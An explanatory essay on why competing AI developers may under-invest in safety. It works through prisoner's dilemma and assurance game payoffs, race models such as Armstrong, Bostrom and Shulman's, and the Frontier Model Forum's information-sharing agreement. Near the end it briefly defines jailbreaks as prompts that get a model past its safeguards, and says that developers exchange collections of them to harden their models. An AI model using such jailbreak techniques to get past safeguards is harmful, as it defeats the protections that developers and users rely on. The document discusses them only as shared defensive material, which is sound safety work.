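# Why competing AI developers reach outcomes none of them wants, and how cooperation might prevent it

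## Why competing firms can reach an outcome all of them dislike

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, investors and skilled staff, and each gains from selling a strong model before its rivals do. Buyers usually benefit from this competition because it lowers prices and raises quality. But it can also leave every company worse off than it could have been, even when each makes a sensible choice given what it expects the others to do. Safety work is the standard example. Testing a model before release takes time and money, and a company that does much more of it than its rivals may fall behind, so every company may do less testing than they would all like.

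In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, an outcome is Pareto-inefficient if some alternative would leave at least one party better off and no party worse off. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A Nash equilibrium can be Pareto-inefficient, so parties can remain in an outcome even when all of them know of a better one. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe a collective action problem as a situation in which all parties would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes, given what it expects the others to do, that it does better by not cooperating. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, so they were describing a problem that their own employer shared.

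### Two developers in a prisoner's dilemma

In a simple example, two developers, A and B, are each about to release a similar model. Each chooses between "careful" (full testing, and a delay if the tests find a problem) and "fast" (less testing and an earlier release) without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are illustrative. They represent how much each company values the result overall, with A's number first in each pair.

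| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If one company is fast and its rival is careful, the fast company takes most of the market and gets 5, while the careful one gets 0. If both are careful, they share the market and their products are sound. If both are fast, they also share the market, because neither gains a lead, but their products are more likely to fail.

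Now consider A's choice. If B is careful, A gets 5 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. Fast is better in either case, so A does not even need to guess what B will do. B's position is identical. Both choose fast and both get 1, when both could have had 3. That result is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, and it is Pareto-inefficient. (The lopsided results, 5 and 0, are Pareto-efficient, because any change from them would hurt the company with 5. Efficiency in this sense has nothing to do with fairness.)

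A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, tried it on colleagues in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to make the idea accessible to psychologists.

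Both companies in the example may understand the table perfectly, and neither is reckless. Trusting each other more would not help, because it would increase what each expects to gain by being fast. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. Being careful then gives A an average of 3*p* points, and being fast gives it 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The advantage of being fast is therefore 1 + *p*, which rises from 1 point when A is sure B will be fast to 2 points when A is sure B will be careful.

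### An assurance game

Suppose instead that winning alone with a poorly tested model is worth less. The model might fail in public and cost the winner its reputation, or the company's own staff might care about the harm it does. The table could then look like this:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to be careful if B is careful (4 against 3), but still prefers to be fast if B is fast (2 against 0). There are two Nash equilibria, one with both companies careful and one with both fast. Both companies prefer the careful one but can get stuck in the fast one.

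This is an assurance game, in which each party wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Philosophers often call it the stag hunt, after Rousseau's remark that a man hunting deer with others will leave his post if a hare runs by. Skyrms (2001) argued in *The Stag Hunt* that the game deserves as much attention as the prisoner's dilemma, because the rational choice in it depends on a player's beliefs about the other player.

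How confident is confident enough? With *p* again as the probability that B is careful:

- being careful is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- being fast is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Being careful is at least as good as being fast when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A company that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being careful will therefore choose fast, for an expected payoff of 2.5 rather than 2. Doubt alone can lead both companies to do this, even though each would much rather both were careful.

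More companies make this harder. Suppose there are five developers, and the careful ones lose out if even one company is fast. Each company must then believe there is at least a 2/3 chance that all four of its rivals will be careful. If it treats their choices as independent, it needs a little over 90% confidence in each, since 0.904 to the fourth power is about 0.67. Skyrms quotes David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people hardly could.

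### Enforcement or confidence

In the prisoner's dilemma, something has to change the payoffs before both developers will choose to be careful. Suppose they sign an enforceable agreement under which a company that goes fast loses 3 points. Going fast now yields 2 points instead of 5 against a careful rival, and −2 instead of 1 against a fast one, so being careful is better in both cases. Any penalty above 2 points would work, provided that someone can detect the breach and impose the penalty. Promises without a penalty don't help here, because a company that believes its rival will be careful still does better by going fast.

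In the assurance game, companies don't need a penalty to be careful. Each already wants to be careful if its rival is, but lacks evidence that the rival will be. Published test results or an outside inspector's report could provide that evidence. A penalty would also work, but it would involve lawyers and regulators in a problem that credible information could solve.

Which game frontier developers are in therefore matters, but nobody has measured their payoffs. Journalists tend to assume the prisoner's dilemma, the harsher of the two, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet some of the people quoted in that article sound like players in an assurance game. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared an AI-driven explosion of capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Someone who believes that would see little value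 in being the company that sets it off. This belief is relevant because the tables differ in whether a company would rather win alone by cutting corners or share the market with a careful rival.

Firms' incentives to race can change over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a formal model of two racing firms to show that racing is the stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low. At moderate risk, racing and pacing (limiting how fast capabilities advance) are both stable, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. Repeated dealings can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because a company that cheats may lose its rival's cooperation later.

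Companies may also disagree about the danger, which is probably more realistic. If A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the assurance game, A goes fast whatever B does. B would be careful if A were, but it can predict that A will go fast, so it does too. One company that values winning alone over shared caution is therefore enough to prevent cooperation. Only changing A's payoffs would help, since A would go fast even if B were reassured.

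There is little evidence on how people behave in such a position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played companies in two-player races. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but added to their own risk of losing everything at the end. The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Unsafe play did not differ between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In analyses added afterwards, an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round did predict an unsafe choice. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The response to opponents' choices fits the idea that people match what their rivals do, but an unplanned analysis of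 online volunteers is weak evidence about large companies.

### What already keeps products safe

Most industries do not race to the bottom on safety, and Askell and colleagues pointed to three outside pressures to explain why. Buyers pay less for products they think are unsafe and avoid companies with a bad record. Liability law makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Regulators set minimum standards and punish companies that fall short. Drug companies, for instance, gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues consider the most plausible explanation to be that these pressures have already shifted much of the cost of a failure onto the company responsible.

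The pressures from buyers, liability law and regulators that make other products safer also apply to AI, but they look weaker. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety, just as airline passengers cannot inspect flight software, and even the developer may not know how its system will fail. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor policy if the first accident could do irreversible harm. Liability is limited because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, which gives it reason to underweight a catastrophe far larger than its assets. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and developers who dislike the rules can move to another country. Askell and her co-authors made these arguments when hardly any law dealt with AI specifically, so the point about regulation is more dated than the rest.

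Competition then weakens the remaining incentives. A company with no rivals can weigh another month of testing against a month's delay in revenue. If it has a close rival, it must also consider the risk of losing its place, even though the extra month adds no more safety than it would without one. So it tests less, which improves its expected position, worsens its rival's, and gives the rival a reason to cut testing too. In the worst case, according to the paper, companies could keep cutting until winning was barely worthwhile.

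All this assumes a real advantage in coming first, as Askell and colleagues acknowledged. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. If that holds for AI, the pressure to rush is milder than it appears in the tables. Askell and colleagues also assumed that companies care only about profit. They did not believe this but chose it as a kind of worst case, and they cautioned that treating companies this way can help make it true.

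### Five factors that make cooperation easier

To cooperate, in this paper, means to keep up an acceptable level of safety work. It does not mean to stop competing: two careful developers can still fight over price, features and customers. The paper gives a general version of the calculation above. Call the payoff when both are careful *a*, the payoff to a lone careful company *b*, the payoff to a lone fast company *c*, and the payoff when both are fast *d*. A company should be careful when

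*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of the five quantities in this expression corresponds to one of the paper's five factors. The last column below gives the confidence a company needs in the assurance game after one payoff improves by one point and the others stay the same. Before any improvement, the confidence needed was 2/3.

| Factor | Quantity | Change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
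| High trust | *p*, the chance that the rival is careful | *p* rises | 2/3, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | *a*, both careful | 4 to 5 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | *b*, lone careful company | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | *c*, lone fast company | 3 to 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | *d*, both fast | 2 to 1 | 1/2 |

The four payoffs have equal effects only because of the particular numbers used here, but the direction of each effect is the same in assurance games generally. Shared downside makes a mutual rush worse, but it also helps prevent one, because a company with less to gain from a mutual rush has less reason to join it.

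OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, gives examples of the factors. Developers can build trust by being open about what they spend on safety. Fraud specialists from different firms show shared upside when they meet to compare methods. A European rule against lead solder in electronics illustrates low exposure, because a manufacturer that ignores the rule cannot sell in the EU, so manufacturers that obey lose nothing to it. A company that made a non-standard USB connector would have a low advantage, since the connector would fit almost nobody's devices. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant illustrates shared downside. It damaged the whole industry, and American nuclear operators then set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants.

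The solder and connector examples offer limited encouragement for AI because in both cases rule-breakers are shut out of the market, either by law or because their products are incompatible. A customer can plug a hastily tested AI model into its software just as easily as a well-tested one. The nuclear example is closer to the AI case. Observers generally rate the nuclear body above Responsible Care, a similar scheme in the chemical industry, but Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. So even the best example of self-regulation may have succeeded partly because of outside enforcement.

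The factors also work differently in a prisoner's dilemma, where a one-point change in any single payoff would not make a company better off switching to careful. Before a company would want to match a careful rival, the payoff to a lone fast company would have to fall from 5 to below 3, or the payoff to mutual care rise from 3 to above 5. Until then, more trust that a rival will be careful only increases the temptation to go fast, as the earlier calculation showed. High trust therefore helps only once the payoffs make it worthwhile to match a careful rival.

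Real companies also do not have just two clear options. They can spend more or less on safety, they can neglect it without meaning to, and their rivals may be unable to tell whether they have kept their word. The paper acknowledges all of this. These complications matter most for trust, which can break down when a company wrongly suspects its rival of cutting corners. The company may then cut corners itself, giving the rival good reason to do the same.

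### Loss to the firms and loss to the public

The tables show only the outcomes for the two developers. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer scores 2 points lower when both rush than when both are careful. They inflict this loss on each other, and both would benefit from ending it.

A failed AI system may also hurt people who neither made it nor bought it, as a car with bad brakes may hit a pedestrian. Economists call this a negative externality, and companies leave it out of their payoffs unless courts, regulators or their own consciences make them count it. Even an agreement that is ideal for the developers may therefore involve too little care for everyone else. The public can also lose when the companies have no collective action problem. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count a disaster only as the end of their own profits, and when the risk is low enough, both prefer racing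 to pacing. Neither would then gain from an agreement to slow down, so only outside pressure would slow them, whatever the danger to bystanders.

The two interests can also conflict. If "careful" in the prisoner's dilemma means keeping prices high and "fast" means cutting them, each company still undercuts the other, and both earn 1 when they could have earned 3. As Askell and colleagues note, a price war is also a collective action problem, but a mostly welcome one. If customers gain 8 points when prices are low and 2 when they are high, an agreement to keep prices high earns the two companies 4 more points together, but their customers lose 6, partly because they pay more and partly because some stop buying. The price war is Pareto-inefficient only if we ignore the customers. Antitrust law exists largely to prevent companies from agreeing to keep prices high.

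An agreement to release AI models more slowly lowers the risk of harm, but it also keeps a useful product from people who want it. Suppose that, before counting accidents, the public gains 8 points from models released quickly and 6 from models released after careful testing. If quick release brings expected harm of 10 and careful release brings expected harm of 1, the public is far better off with the agreement (5 against −2). If quick release brings expected harm of only 2, the public is slightly worse off with the agreement (5 against 6), while the developers gain as much as before. The developers are equally willing to sign in both cases, so their willingness is not evidence that the public would benefit.

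## A race between developers, worked through in numbers

The tables above used invented payoffs and gave each company only two choices. A formal model instead derives the payoffs from assumptions about how companies win and what they want. Readers can then change an assumption and see which conclusions still hold.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Many later papers extend or dispute the model. Each team has a fixed capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The risk then depends only on the winner's level of safety, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

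A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A company could have high enmity without any hatred if it expected to lose most of its business to the winner.

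### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose one team leads by 0.2 in capability, both have enmity of 0.5, and both know these numbers. If the leader chose complete safety and still won, it would get 1 and the follower would get 0.5. But the follower could overtake it by choosing safety just below 0.8, and would then get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader then has to give up a little safety to regain first place, the follower cuts its safety further, and so on.

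The cutting stops when winning is no longer worth the risk to the follower. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower must go just below *s* − 0.2 to win, and that is also roughly what winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5*s*. The follower therefore stops undercutting once *s* − 0.2 ≤ 0.5*s*, or *s* ≤ 0.4. For any capability gap Δ, the same reasoning gives the formula in the paper:

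*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

So the leader can afford safety of only 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Each gets 60% less than it would have got from a fully careful leader. (Less safe choices, such as 0.3 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower, are also Nash equilibria, so 0.4 is the most safety the leader can sustain.)

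Other gaps and levels of enmity give these results, with the leader's payoff first in each pair:

| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Payoffs in the race | Payoffs if the leader could be fully careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1, 0.05 | 1, 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4, 0.2 | 1, 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8, 0.4 | 1, 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
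| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8, 0.6 | 1, 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2, 0 | 1, 0 |

Races are dangerous when they are close, because a leader that is far enough ahead has no reason to cut corners. Halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. In the last row, an agreement would be hard to broker. The race is still Pareto-inefficient, because the leader could do better without making the follower worse off, but the follower gets nothing either way and would have no reason to sign without a share of the leader's gains.

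The model can also be used to calculate the penalty needed to enforce a safety agreement. Suppose the leader promises complete safety and the follower promises to match it. Only the follower is tempted to cheat, since the leader already wins. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower's payoff would be 0.8 if it cheated and 0.5 if it complied, so a penalty of 0.3 is enough to deter it. In general the penalty has to be at least *e* − Δ, so it must be largest for bitter rivals with similar capabilities.

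### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and his co-authors compared this case, which they call public information, with two others. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability. Under no information, a team does not know even its own capability, a situation the researchers thought was close to the state of AI research in 2013.

With no information, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*es*/*μ*. But each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and the cut makes that win riskier, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1.

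With private information, a team's safety depends on its own capability: *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), capped at 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks. In a two-team race with enmity of 0.5, a team with capability of 0.3 chooses safety of 0.2, and a team with capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6.

The paper's formulas give the following average chances of disaster for two teams. When *μ* is 1, the most capable team possible would only tie with the least capable if it took full precautions and the other took none. When *μ* is 2, ability counts for twice as much.

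| Information | *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Private | 56% | 67% | 33% |
| Public | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every column, because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from a small cut in safety. "Racing to the Precipice" calls this a curse of too much information. Its abstract puts the point more strongly than the formulas support, because public information is more dangerous than private in the last column but safer in the first, where enmity is lower and ability matters less.

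Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80% with no information, and from 67% to 83% with public information. Private information can reverse the effect. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

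Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended encouraging teams to merge, reducing enmity through shared projects and agreed aims, and favouring technical approaches in which skipping precautions gives a team little advantage. They were more hesitant about secrecy, since it can hinder the trust that agreements need.

### When luck helps decide the winner

In the 2013 model, even the smallest lead in score guarantees victory. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) instead model a contest between two teams in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. A number *m* sets how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 6, a team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time, and a team that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95%. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

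More decisive races were generally more dangerous, because cutting corners was more likely to help a team win. Decisiveness also determined whether public information did harm. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and *μ* of 1.44, public information was more dangerous than private only when *m* was above about 6. When capabilities are public, teams race harder if they discover they are close and relax if they discover they are far apart. The second effect outweighs the first when luck matters more.

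Emery and colleagues also modelled races in which the losers' carelessness adds to the danger, as it would if several companies had powerful systems in use at once. Risk rose as the losers' share of responsibility grew towards half, because losers tend to be the weaker teams that were least careful, and because every team is tempted to leave part of the safety work to the others.

The advice on secrecy depends on *m*. Developers should hide how far they have got if progress comes mainly from scaling up known methods, because a lead is then decisive, but disclose it if many routes are open and luck matters. Nobody has measured *m* for the AI industry, so the advice is hard to apply. The no-information case remains the safest, but companies that sell their models to the public cannot achieve it.

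### Seeing what a rival does

In both models, the teams choose once and cannot respond to each other afterwards, so they can use information only to judge how much they could gain by cutting corners. If companies can see and react to each other's conduct, they can also use information to decide how to respond.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until they stop for good. The danger comes from advancing, and the firms keep earning from what they have already built. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by the point at which the danger of going on outweighs the gain from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms learn of each other's stopping slowly enough, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster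 is certain.

Trust also matters in the model, since a firm may fear that its rival is a type that never stops. If that fear is strong, the firms race until disaster, and if it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to the end. When the fear is moderate, faster detection can even do harm, because it makes it more attractive to wait for the other firm to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, their other model, handles gradual progress better. Firms earn profits throughout and can speed up, slow down or resume at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. The cutoffs between low, moderate and high risk depend on three quantities: how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits (α), how fast a rival's progress lowers them (β), and how fast safety advances compared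 with the firms' top speed (*g*). Racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and pacing is the only stable outcome when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing becomes worthwhile at much lower levels of danger. Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new models until release. At intermediate levels of risk, firms could sustain pacing only if the delay before release was short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lead before its rival can react.

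These findings are compatible with the curse of too much information. Armstrong and colleagues studied teams that learn how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that learn whether their rivals have kept going. An inspector who confirmed that a company had paused, without revealing how close it was to the lead, would provide the useful kind of information and little of the harmful kind.

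### How much better it is to come first

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models two countries rather than two companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses either baseline development or accelerated development, which gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount *c*.

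Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than *c*, they are in an assurance game. With illustrative values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, and a country's expected payoffs are:

| Cost *c* | Both baseline | Accelerating alone | Baseline alone | Both accelerated |
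|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

A larger second prize has a similar effect to a larger shared danger. If *B* rises from 2 to 7 while *c* stays at 1, the gain from accelerating alone falls to 0.75 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The size of the second prize therefore matters a great deal for companies too, because a company that can still run a good business after coming second is much easier to persuade to be careful.

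In the model, a single accelerating country causes the whole cost *c*, and a second adds nothing to it. Once a rival has accelerated, caution has no safety benefit, so mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium. This assumption may make cooperation look harder than it is, and Abraham and her co-authors list it among those that further work could change.

The paper also models the countries investing over many rounds, with a fixed chance of AGI arriving in each. When that chance is low, income along the way matters more than the final prize. Each country can then be deterred from accelerating by the threat that the other will respond by accelerating permanently, if both earn more per round when they hold back than when they both accelerate. The more likely AGI is to arrive soon, the less future income there is to lose, and the weaker the threat becomes. This suggests that an agreement is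 easier to sustain if the parties make it early. The paper itself recommends establishing a shared understanding of the risks and a way to verify each side's commitments.

### Racing at an expected loss

Firms may race to build AGI even when they expect it to do them more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

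An example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how this can be rational. Suppose a safe win is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a catastrophe is worth −30 to each of two firms, and there is a 40% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. The winner expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 and the loser expects −12. If its rival is racing, a firm that joins with an even chance of winning expects the average of the two, −9, which is better than the −12 it gets by staying out. If neither raced, both would get 0, and neither would want to start alone because it would expect −6. Firms in this position have a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, Bueno de Mesquita said that companies' calls for regulation need not come from public-minded restraint.

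Whether limiting resources such as computing power makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they also make it safer, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed, so a limit would backfire. Above it, more resources make AGI more dangerous, and a limit helps. The paper therefore favours combinations of policies, such as limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. It also suggests that a public AI project that puts safety first could help by leading private firms to be more cautious.

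This advice is hard to act on without knowing which side of the cutoff the industry is on, which depends on the firms' private estimates of profit and catastrophe. Having fewer firms also has drawbacks that a model of speed and safety leaves out. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warned that a dominant AI provider could become too big to fail and weaken the government's ability to protect national security.

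*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition pushes firms to deploy AGI as soon as possible despite an expected loss. It proposes legal liability for unsafe deployment as the remedy. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so liability would have to deter firms in advance, by making them fear the smaller disasters that the same faults could cause.

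### A race measured in months

None of these models includes a timeline. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to provide one for three competing labs. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and slower progress leaves more time for safety research.

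| Case | Share spent on capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

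The first row contains Gan's inputs. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of speed so that racing labs would choose the 50% he had assumed. The other rows show how the outcome changes when he alters the competition. The last row describes something close to a halt in capability research, so the 12-month limit is probably a better guide to what a real agreement could achieve.

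Gan's model separates two reasons for racing. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month's delay if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset what they lose by waiting. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. The difference includes 0.5 points because the lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and 7.5 because delay reduces its chance of winning the prize. Competition for the prize is the larger obstacle to delay in this calibration. On average, it accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule when the starting risk is 75%, and 44% when the starting risk is 25%.

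Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk in a race fell from 75% to 53.6%, but the labs also raised their research share from 50% to 75%. Full and immediate publication of capability findings reduced the risk more. No lab could then get ahead, so the labs slowed to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave out a lot, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

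The case for slowing down depends above all on the assumption that extra time produces safety knowledge. In the main calibration, a year of safety research removes about 64% of the hazard at every later stage. If extra time produced no such knowledge, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing labs nor labs bound by a common rule would slow down. Someone who thinks safety research makes little progress without more capable models to study should expect a much smaller benefit from a slowdown than the one calculated here.

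### Whether developers are in a race like this

Models with quite different assumptions show danger rising when the prize depends more on being first, and usually when there are more competitors. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Gan uses the same type of formula as Emery and colleagues to decide who wins. The Chicago firms can also spend only on speed and safety, so the model's setup guarantees that extra speed comes at the expense of safety. Results about information are less stable and depend on how decisive the contest is and whether firms can react.

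The largest omission is customers. In the 2013 model safety only slows a team down, and Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' payoffs. Suppose instead that buyers pay more for safer models, and that the extra income lets a developer recover half of the speed it loses to safety. With a lead of 0.2, the leader in the worked example can then choose safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4 without falling behind. A reader made a related objection to the 2013 paper in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, arguing that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. Both points are strongest for everyday reliability and weaker for rare, severe failures that a buyer would never notice before they happened.

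There may also be no single prize. CNAS sees considerable uncertainty about how the market will divide between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, and how many customers will settle for "good enough" AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race, and questions whether even a clear winner could dominate the losers completely. If the market does divide and the winner can't dominate completely, the reward for speed is smaller than a winner-take-all model implies.

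Firms might also wait too long. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that competition can cause premature release when the first mover has an advantage, but can also make firms hold back to free-ride on a rival's experience. Premature release was more likely when the firms' technologies were similar, which is worrying if frontier developers rely on similar methods.

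Differences in how much companies worry about catastrophe may offer less protection than one would hope. *Competitively irresponsible* (2025) models players who choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology, when tighter restrictions make it less useful in competition. In any equilibrium where players don't randomize their choices, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if some worry much more about catastrophe than others. If real companies behave this way, a company's stated concern for safety is a poor guide to how it will act under pressure.

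It is also harder than it seems to infer what the heads of the companies want. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Telling the two games apart would require knowing whether either company would keep its word once it was sure that the others had stopped.

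## Sharing safety information and testing each other's models

Frontier developers can cooperate in some ways without any of them slowing down. They warn each other about weaknesses in their models and run their safety tests on rivals' models. In one case, a developer let competitors use a model it had kept off the market.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by its member companies, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. The Forum's executive director named the same six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee in June 2026. They do not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

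In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of prompting a model that get it past its safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
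- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to operate autonomously

The agreement also allows recipients to use the information only to make AI safer and more secure, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a company that receives a set of jailbreaks may add them to its tests or train its model to resist them.

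The Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum next, starting with other frontier developers. By May it credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" but did not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell how much they mattered. The full agreement is not public either, and a participant in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that this leaves it unclear whether or how members enforce it.

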